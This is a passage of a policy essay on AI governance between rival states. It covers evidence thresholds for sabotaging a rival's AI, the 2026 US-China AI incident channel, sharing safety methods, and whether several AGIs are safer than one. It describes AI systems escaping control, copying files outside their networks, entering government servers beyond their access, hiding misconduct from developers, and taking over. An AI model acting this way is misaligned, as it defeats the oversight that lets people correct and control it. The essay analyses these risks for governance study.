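| Both sources report a sign | 36 | 36 | 64 |

The evidence is equally good in the first and last rows. The strictest rule prevents 288 of the 324 mistaken attacks that the loosest rule would cause, but it misses four times as many dangerous systems. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If a single source found a sign in 80 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones, a state relying on it would attack 45 safe systems and miss 20 dangerous ones.

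The right rule also depends on whether an attack would work. If an attack does the same expected damage whether or not the alarm is true, it is worthwhile only when:

chance of danger × chance that the attack prevents a disaster × cost of the disaster > cost of the attack

Suppose a disaster would be ten times as harmful as an attack, including the risk of war. If the attack had an even chance of preventing the disaster, a state would need to believe the disaster was more than 20 percent likely to justify attacking. One warning sign would be enough, because it raises the estimate to 25 percent. If the attack had only a one-in-four chance of success, the threshold would be 40 percent. The state would then need signs from both sources, which together raise the estimate to 50 percent. If the attack was likely to cause a war as bad as the disaster, no amount of evidence would justify it.

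Because MAIM escalates in stages, a state can accept weaker evidence for a limited measure than for a missile strike. This helps most when the danger develops slowly. If an AI may be about to escape, waiting for a second source could mean missing the last chance to stop it. But skipping the early stages would make a mistake far more harmful.

The threat of attack can also make the evidence worse. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide accidents, move its work to secret sites and punish engineers who talk. Its rival then receives fewer true warnings and must act on weaker evidence or wait longer. Even the owner of an escaped system might keep quiet, because admitting the escape could invite an attack.

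## Channels for warning a rival about an AI incident

A government that has lost control of an AI may decide to admit it, perhaps because the system's code is about to reach a rival's networks and look like an attack. It then needs to know whom to tell, and the rival needs to know how to respond. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel, through which one government would tell the other about a serious AI incident. They have published almost nothing about how it will work.

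### What a warning must pass through

In the opening example, engineers found their state's system copying files to computers outside its network. A warning about such an incident helps a rival only if five conditions are met. Somebody has to detect the problem and report it to the government. The government has to decide to disclose it. The rival needs a named recipient who is on duty and has the authority to pass the message upwards. Both sides need to mean the same thing by an incident. They also need some agreement on what each will do next, for instance that the sender will disconnect the affected site and the receiver will not use the emergency to attack.

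Suppose each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A perfect telephone line would ensure only that the warning reaches the right recipient, raising the chance to 41 percent. If the two states also agreed on what counts as an incident and how to respond to a warning, the chance would reach 64 percent. The rest depends on whether a state detects the incident and is willing to report it, and no treaty can guarantee either.

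A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have seen an American intrusion into a government network, while Washington might have seen a company's security lapse.

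A government might keep quiet about an AI incident for the same reasons it would dismiss a rival's warning, such as embarrassment and lost exports. It might also fear sabotage, and explaining what went wrong could reveal how capable a secret system is, where it runs and what it was doing.

But an early call can stop the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. The rival may be able to block the system's access to its own computers, or may find the same flaw in a model of its own. A state that reports its accidents can also more easily ask others to report theirs. Staying silent also carries the risk of being found out. Suppose an admission does a government 10 units of harm, while silence does none if nobody finds out and 30 if somebody does. Silence then does less expected harm only if the chance of discovery is below one third. If an admission might invite sabotage, and so does 25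 units of harm, the government will prefer silence unless discovery is more than 83 percent likely. Better monitoring by outsiders would make warnings more common by raising the chance of discovery.

### The US-China record of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before contact lapsed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI again. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

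China's interest in crisis communication is easier to believe because Beijing had a selfish reason to want it. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected Anthropic's limited release of Mythos was hype, or a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication.

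By July, officials were planning US-China talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trade negotiators took charge of the subject because, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, they already met often and had a fairly stable channel of communication. The analysis also predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

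On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to the Associated Press story *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). China's state news agency wrote only that the two men had discussed AI issues. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks.

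A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), suggests that a near-accident prompted the proposal. CNN revealed the false AI report about a Chinese ship on 18 September, two days before the talks. Neither government has linked the two events. Officials had planned the talks by July, so the revelation cannot explain why they met, but it may have made an alert system look more urgent.

The governments published their results after Xi's visit to Washington. Late on 25 September came a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its version on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two side by side:

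| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text does not support this. According to Huxiu, when the Foreign Ministry was asked about the new name, it replied that it respected the American wording, which is not the same as adopting it. The American term is already open to confusion, and having two names could make this worse, because either side could say that an incident fell outside the channel's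 scope.

At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system caused a military incident, officials would need to know whether to use the military line or the AI safety channel.

The United States and China agreed to the AI channel in principle. Huxiu reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had described the hotline as still a concept. Bessent appeared on an Axios programme on 3 October, a week after the summit, and Brown (2026) still described the system as a future proposal in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Guo was also cautious, saying in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) that China is willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, but that the United Nations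 is the main channel for governing AI.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list pre-release testing or human authority over decisions as topics.

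### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the last day of the two-day Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

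The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him describing the scope in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a system that shuts an intruder out of a military network, but the other two probably would not. Governments have most reason to delegate decisions to AI in fast exchanges of that kind.

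Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right, since such accounts leave out a great deal and Xi's call for human control is compatible with what Bessent described. When Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment. The Shenzhen understanding is wider, but its wording comes from one participant's television interview, so an American official who later accused China of breaking it would have no common text to cite.

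Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, although both governments had promised one by the end of November. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the governments have not published

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes listed the main unresolved questions: who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, and what each side should do after an alert. Neither government's account of the meeting supplied these details. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

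The threshold for sending a warning is hard to set. Huxiu, citing American press reports, describes a channel for incidents that might seriously threaten national security, such as an AI running out of control, a link to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or an attack on critical infrastructure. It also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which counted 1,664 cases of AI escaping human control between February and 9 August 2026. Most did no real damage. If one in a hundred had qualified, the two governments would have exchanged about 17 alerts in six months, perhaps enough for officials to start treating them as routine. A much higher threshold would exclude the early signs that give a rival time to prepare.

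Somebody must also decide whether a particular incident crosses the threshold. If each state judges for itself, an embarrassed government can decide that its accident was too small to report. If the states judge jointly, one of them has to disclose an incident before it learns whether disclosure was required. According to Huxiu, China insists on equal treatment and fears a definition written by one side. The commentary proposes no solution, and no third party has the right to inspect the records.

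The published texts also don't mention the companies that run most frontier models. The US government cannot report an accident that a company has not yet noticed or has not disclosed. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins only when it searched old records. For a channel between governments to work, each country needs to require its AI developers to report incidents to the government.

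### How earlier arrangements performed

Governments have tried several designs of warning channel for nuclear danger and military accidents, and they specified some of them in much more detail than the AI channel.

| Arrangement | What a state must report | Who receives the message | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Nothing in particular | Staffed terminals in Washington and Moscow | Nothing in particular |
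| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents and warning-system alarms that could risk nuclear war | The other government, by hotline if urgent | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Radioactive releases that could affect safety in another country | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The sender supplies details and updates |
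| US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | Nothing in particular | The other defence ministry | Nothing in particular |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The hotline between Washington and Moscow grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. It was a teletype link because writing is less open to mistranslation than speech. Its first serious use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft flying towards the area were going to the ship's aid. A government might similarly explain strange traffic from an escaped AI before its rival had to guess at the cause. But when Jimmy Carter used the line in December 1979 to protest against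 the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow replied with a denial that he thought plainly false.

Under the 1971 agreement, each side also promised to notify the other at once if an accidental or unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, or if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects. The two sides routinely gave advance notice of missile launches, a practice that a further agreement extended in 1988, but they did not routinely report accidents. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer judged it a false alarm, and the incident became public only in the 1990s. The agreement arguably covered it, but reporting it would have revealed to Washington that Soviet early warning was unreliable.

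The 1986 nuclear accident convention, adopted after Chernobyl, comes closest to a complete warning system. It specifies which facilities it covers, requires each country to maintain a contact point, and lists what a report must contain. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan was reporting to the IAEA within hours, though other governments complained about the quality of the information. The convention worked less well in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected the Mayak plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country reported an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that the duty to report had never applied. The convention also makes reporting voluntary for nuclear weapons accidents, and a similar exemption for military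 AI would exclude many of the systems that worry rivals most.

The lines between Washington and Beijing have worked less well. The two countries opened a presidential hotline in 1998, but when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that Beijing described as a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

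These failures had little to do with equipment. A Chinese officer who answers the telephone may have no authority to speak until the leadership has decided its position. Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage speeding, because they think Americans would operate more boldly near China's coast if they could count on a call to defuse an accident. The worry is reasonable. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, a small safety improvement can also make states bolder.

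Still, the AI channel might do better. In 2001 and 2023 the callers wanted to discuss a dispute that was already public, in which each side blamed the other. A government that reports its own runaway system is offering information the receiver wants. China also has reason to listen if, as Lee argues, it fears American cyber tools. Regular test messages, which Soviet and American operators exchanged throughout the Cold War, would show whether anybody answers. It would also help to have a standing rule that the duty officer may confirm receipt without comment, because the Americans did not get even a confirmation in the hours after the Hainan collision.

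### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Besides warning a rival about an accident that has already begun, a state can help the rival avoid one. The United States did this with permissive action links, the locks on its nuclear weapons. In December 1962, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton explained the American approach in a public speech so that the Soviets could learn of it without formal negotiations.

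In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States has shared some nuclear safety technologies with rivals and withheld others. He argues that the reasons include the complexity of the technology as well as politics. A rival can adopt a simple device from a general description, but a complex one depends on know-how that engineers have never fully written down. To pass it on, they have to work closely with the rival's engineers, which requires trust and exposes more secrets.

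In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material, and their scientists built personal ties over years of visits. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories ended after a few years amid American accusations of nuclear spying. When the United States later offered to help Pakistan protect its arsenal, Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

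If Ding is right, some AI safety methods should be easier to share between countries than others. A company can publish a test for dangerous capabilities, or a warning that penalising a model's written reasoning hides misconduct, and foreign engineers can use it the same day. Training a model to stay honest under pressure probably depends much more on unwritten experience. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described mostly involves methods that are easy to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, also expects cooperation to start with limited, non-sensitive technical information. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo goes further and asks Washington to consider including China in shared arrangements for using frontier models to protect critical infrastructure.

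The main objection is that helping a rival with safety also speeds up its AI development. Unlike a lock on a bomb, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful, making an AI follow instructions reliably makes it more useful to a company or an army. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly as a safety method, and it became a foundation of the commercial chatbot industry. Triolo's proposal has the same problem, since models that help defend networks can also help attack them.

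Some invented numbers show when the objection succeeds. Suppose state A has a 70 percent chance of winning a race and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. State B has a 30 percent chance of winning, with a 30 percent risk of disaster. The total risk is:

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%

If A shares a method that cuts B's risk to 20 percent but raises B's chance of winning to 40 percent, the total risk falls to 14 percent. Sharing stops reducing the total risk only if B's chance of winning rises to at least 60 percent. A government that also fears a rival's victory would stop sharing well before that point.

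Publishing a test for dangerous behaviour is therefore easier to justify than publishing a training method that makes models more capable. But once a test is public, a developer can train a model to pass it without making the model safe. A state could share the test's general design and keep some questions secret, though its rival would then have to accept part of the result without being able to check it.

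## Why the net effect on catastrophic risk is hard to forecast

A government that shares safety tests with a rival may make the rival's system less likely to fail. It is harder to say whether the world is safer with two national AGI systems than with one, because the second could cause a disaster but could also help defend against the first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Researchers disagree about whether having several systems raises or lowers the chance of such a catastrophe.

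### Whether many systems are safer than one

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that many AGIs are probably safer than one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others and becomes superintelligent, it has a 10 percent chance of being on humanity's side, whereas if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome because enough aligned systems might protect people even if most systems were misaligned. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

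The argument that several AGI systems are safer than one is stronger when there are many systems. If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent with ten systems but only 19 percent with two. A national system might also be aligned with its government rather than with humanity as a whole, and could then help start a war on that government's orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AGIs. If such conflicts were likely enough, a single system might be safer, so they call their conclusion tentative.

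Their paper also suggests that several systems may not survive for long. In their model, the first AGI permanently disables the second if:

time to attack < second system's lag + time to defend

In the model, if the second AGI arrives an average of 60 units of time after the first, and an attack takes 6 units to prepare and a defence 3, the first system is almost certain to end up alone. If the average lag is 15 and an attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. If the current American lead of at least four months lasted until AGI, the Chinese system would survive only if an attack took more than four months to prepare. But in the model, the defender starts preparing only when its own AGI is ready, while China already has nuclear weapons it could use to deter an attack.

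In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects a multipolar outcome because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware has physical limits and competitors are closely matched. On this view, a single dominant AI would also be more dangerous, since its developers would have to align it perfectly on the first attempt.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take nearly the opposite view. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction no matter who built it. If they are right, an aligned American system would not protect anyone from a misaligned Chinese one, or the reverse, and each additional project would add to the risk of disaster. They also doubt that defensive technology can keep up with new weapons, especially biological ones, so they are pessimistic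 about a stable multipolar world.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a good system could stop a bad one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research on cybersecurity suggesting that this depends on investment. If an attacker and a defender each invest only enough to find one hole in a network, they will probably find different holes, and the attacker will get in. If both invest enough to find nearly all the holes, the defender can close them first. Two rich states might therefore protect their networks well, but this would not help much against a new disease.

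Even if no system defeats the others, people may still lose control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that many misaligned systems could together disempower humanity while competing with each other. Similarly, humans have far more power than chimpanzees even though no single person or institution rules the world. Two national systems could balance each other and still leave people with little power.

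Rivalry could also make a confrontation between AGIs and humans happen sooner. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one of two misaligned AGIs might move against humans early to get ahead of the other. The suggestion is informal because the paper's mathematics covers only one AGI facing a united humanity. Humans might try to play several AGIs off against each other, but the paper describes this strategy as hard to model.

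A single AGI system would be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that the people who controlled it could take over the world by force or by manipulating whole populations, and that probably nobody can be trusted with such power. A second system in a rival state might prevent this, but it would also give a second group the means to attempt a takeover.

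### How many failures a rival would have to contain

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows what each side of the dispute assumes. Suppose each of two national systems has an independent 10 percent chance of failing badly enough to cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it. If nobody can stop a failed system, as Barnett and Scher believe of a misaligned superintelligence, the total risk is:

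1 − 0.9² = 19%

If a working system always stops a failed one, a catastrophe happens only when both fail:

0.1² = 1%

The truth probably lies between these extremes. To contain a failure in its rival's system, a state has to see it, believe what it sees and respond well. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The states then contain 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent, of failures. If each failure has this chance of containment, even when both systems fail, each system has an 8.5 percent chance of an uncontained failure. The total risk is:

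1 − (1 − 0.085)² ≈ 16%

That is lower than 19 percent but higher than the 10 percent risk from one system with nobody to contain it. Even if the states believed every true sign they saw, they would contain only 30 percent of failures, and the total risk would still be about 14 percent. They would have to contain about 49 percent of failures to bring the risk from two systems down to 10 percent.

The states would have to do still better if their rivalry created new dangers. A race might lead developers to cut corners, and a false alarm might start a war.

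| Assumption about the two systems | Share of failures the states must contain | Chance of success needed at each step, if equal |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of failing | 49% | 79% |
| Racing raises that chance to 15% | 66% | 87% |
| False alarms instead add a 5% risk of catastrophic war | 73% | 90% |
| Both dangers apply | 82% | 94% |

These thresholds are high because a failure at any step lets the catastrophe happen. They would be slightly higher if a state whose own system had failed could not help contain the other system.

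The comparison so far understates the risk from a single system because it leaves out domination. Suppose a single system that works as intended has a 10 percent chance of helping its owner establish a tyranny bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The total risk from one system is then also 19 percent. If a second system removed the danger of domination, having two would be at least as safe, even if the states never managed to contain a failure. Someone who fears tyranny and someone who fears war could therefore agree on every other number here and reach opposite conclusions.

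### How shared flaws change the result

The two systems might not fail independently, since they could inherit the same flaw from a common model or similar training. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes both systems fail, and that separate flaws raise each system's total chance of failure to 10 percent.

If any failure is fatal, the shared flaw lowers the total risk from 19 percent to about 15 percent, because more failures happen together and there are fewer cases in which at least one system fails. If only a joint failure is fatal, the risk rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent, because when one system fails, the other is more likely to fail too. A government that relies on its rival as a safeguard should therefore want the two systems to be different, while one that thinks any failure is fatal has, on these numbers, a reason to prefer similar systems.

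Shared flaws could also affect containment. If both systems had the same blind spot, each state's AI might overlook signs of failure in the other. If the chance of seeing a failure fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the risk would rise from the 16 percent in the earlier calculation to about 18 percent. But a state that had already found the flaw in its own system would be more likely to believe a warning about its rival's. Raising the chance of belief from 0.5 to 0.9 would, alone, lower the risk from 16 percent to about 14. To tell which effect was stronger, a government would have to know which flaws the systems shared, and its rival would probably keep that information secret.

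### Why reducing one risk can raise another

The calculation so far has treated the failure of an AI system as one kind of event, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks. A misaligned AGI might take over because power would help it achieve almost any goal. People might use an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else. A state might start a preventive war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions might weaken society until several of its systems collapsed together. Finally, people might gradually hand over so many decisions to well-behaved AI that they could no longer take them back.

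They use this list in their "many risks" argument against racing. Only the first risk requires a misaligned AI, so solving alignment would not make a race safe. The five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one risk still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14 percent. A system that was safe when a state first used it could become dangerous later, as the technology or the people in charge changed.

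However, the risks may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI could make misuse more likely, because a dictator needs an AI that obeys. In their paper on misuse, they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although better ones might not. Suppose a technique cuts the risk of a takeover from 10 percent to 4 but raises the risk of misuse from 3 percent to 8. The total, calculated as if the two risks were independent, falls only from about 13 percent to 12.

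Barnett and Scher compare four approaches to governing AI and rate each on four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", in which the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global ability to halt AI development, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US project to gain control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
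| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If the United States replaced private development with a national project, the rating for misuse would fall from high to low, because fewer people would have access to the strongest models. But the ratings for war and lock-in would rise from medium to high. These ratings don't show whether total risk would rise or fall, because that depends on how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do. Barnett and Scher favour the halt, which has the best ratings, but they call it difficult to implement. A failed attempt could leave the world with one of the other three approaches.

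Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of a rogue AI, but are also less likely to start a preventive war over it. Convincing them that the danger is real could therefore make them more careful with AI at home but also more willing to start such a war. An AGI that seems aligned can also make people careless. Rendall and colleagues compare it to nuclear deterrence, which many people assume will work forever because it has worked so far.

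### Why the usual forecasting methods struggle

There is no record of rival states running AGI from which to estimate the risk, as insurers estimate the risk of house fires from past fires. The Cold War offers some lessons about suspicion between nuclear powers, but it was a single rivalry, and nuclear weapons could not hide their own faults, as an AGI might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard highly capable AI is to align until such systems exist.

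Events will be slow to show whose forecast was right, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 1 percent. If the decade passes safely, the first will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then give the second about a 52 percent chance of being right, up from 50 percent.

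Smaller accidents would provide more evidence, but they would not determine how governments respond. Carlsmith calls such accidents "warning shots" and gives several reasons not to rely on them. Developers may notice a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems may cause fewer visible accidents because they hide misconduct better. Even if careful developers stop, others may continue for profit or power. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on global warming in the 1980s, but governments have still not solved it.

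Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a government tightens its controls in response to a high estimate of the risk, the catastrophe may not happen and the estimate will look too high. The same estimate might lead another government to speed up development, because it thinks its developers are more careful than its rival's. A forecaster would have to predict both reactions and how each government would respond to the other.

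AI changes faster than people can study it. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. By the time Rendall and colleagues cited that survey in October 2026, many people expected this within a decade. If AGI arrives much sooner than expected, governments will have less time to develop inspections or learn to trust each other's warnings, so a forecast of the risk may be wrong even if its author understood the dangers.

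### What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events, and 80 subject experts estimated various risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of all people within a five-year period by 2100 at 12 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives figures of 3 percent for the AI experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters.

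*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds over the four months of the tournament. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This might reflect general optimism or pessimism, although someone who expects AI to help terrorists build weapons would have good reason to link the risks.

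The superforecasters' past success is a reason to trust their lower estimates. Another is that the tournament participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every risk, though predicting opinions is different from predicting AI. But Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did so in July 2025. The experts know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI may also be more likely to study its dangers.

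*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in April and May 2023 that looked for the causes of this disagreement. The project brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the two sides partly matched the split in the tournament.

Individual researchers have given much higher figures for extinction than the tournament did. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Shendruk (2026) objects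 in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them.

Probability estimates of catastrophic risk can be useful as summaries of a person's judgement, even though nobody could have calculated them from past cases. Governments have to make decisions about AI with or without good data. Carlsmith argues that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when they make no explicit forecast.

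Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can be unstable. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 rose from about 5 percent in April 2021 to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Carlsmith reached the original figure by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, from the invention of powerful AI to the permanent loss of human control. Small changes to these probabilities compound. If each claim had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the result would be about 5 percent. Raising each chance to 70 percent would raise the result to about 12 percent.

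Some surveys do not ask for a probability of catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent could favour this as strongly as someone who thinks it is 50 percent. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of respondents thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043, but such an AI might still fail to get much power.

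The wording of a question can also exclude some of the dangers of rivalry. In 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asked about two kinds of catastrophe that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the first could have any cause, while AI had to cause the second directly. If China attacked an American data centre because it feared superintelligence and a nuclear war followed, the war would count as the first kind but perhaps not the second. The panel also repeats some questions, which makes it easier to see how opinions change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how it repeated its 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

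An estimate of the total risk from AI does not show whether two national systems are safer than one. Researchers could ask forecasters for the chance of catastrophe if only the United States had AGI, and again if China had it too. But the two scenarios would differ in other ways. If only one state has AGI, progress has probably accelerated suddenly, which would be dangerous in itself. If forecasters gave that scenario a higher risk, the reason might be the speed of progress rather than the absence of a second system.

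### Scenario exercises and war games

Scenario exercises explore several possible futures without estimating how likely they are. In March 2025, a Canadian think tank and the government's Privy Council Office invited about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to a one-day workshop in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible situations in 2030 that differ in how capable AI is, how well people can control it and how many developers lead the field.

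Three of them involve superintelligence. If two or more actors have systems they can control, the main danger is a very fast war. If only one does, the main danger is global tyranny. If nobody can control the systems, humanity's existence is at risk however many there are. The workshop's recommendations include arms-control agreements, limits on AI in important military decisions, and preventing anybody from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

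The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected dangers, including some that looked unlikely, so the exercise cannot show which is most probable. It also treats the main dangers separately, though they might occur together. If an American system escaped while a Chinese one still obeyed its owners, Beijing would face a rogue AI and the risk of war with the United States at the same time. Measures for one problem could make the other worse. For instance, Chinese forces might have to shut down American computers to stop the rogue system, which could make war more likely.

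War games show how such decisions might unfold, but their results also vary. Most of the language models in Rivera and colleagues' study rarely or never used nuclear weapons, while those in Payne's games usually did. The studies used different models and rules, so averaging their results would not give a meaningful probability of war. Games with human players can also mislead, because a real government might fear retaliation more than the players in the tabletop exercises David Abecassis described, who often resorted to sabotage.

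Game designers also decide what the players know. If they tell a player that a rival's AI has escaped, the player doesn't have to detect the escape or decide whether to believe the report, so the game can test only the response. A more useful game would give each side incomplete and sometimes false reports, and let the side whose system had escaped decide whether to admit it. Repeating it with different players could show which kinds of evidence people tend to believe, but not how often a real system would escape or whether the first sign would reach the other state in time.
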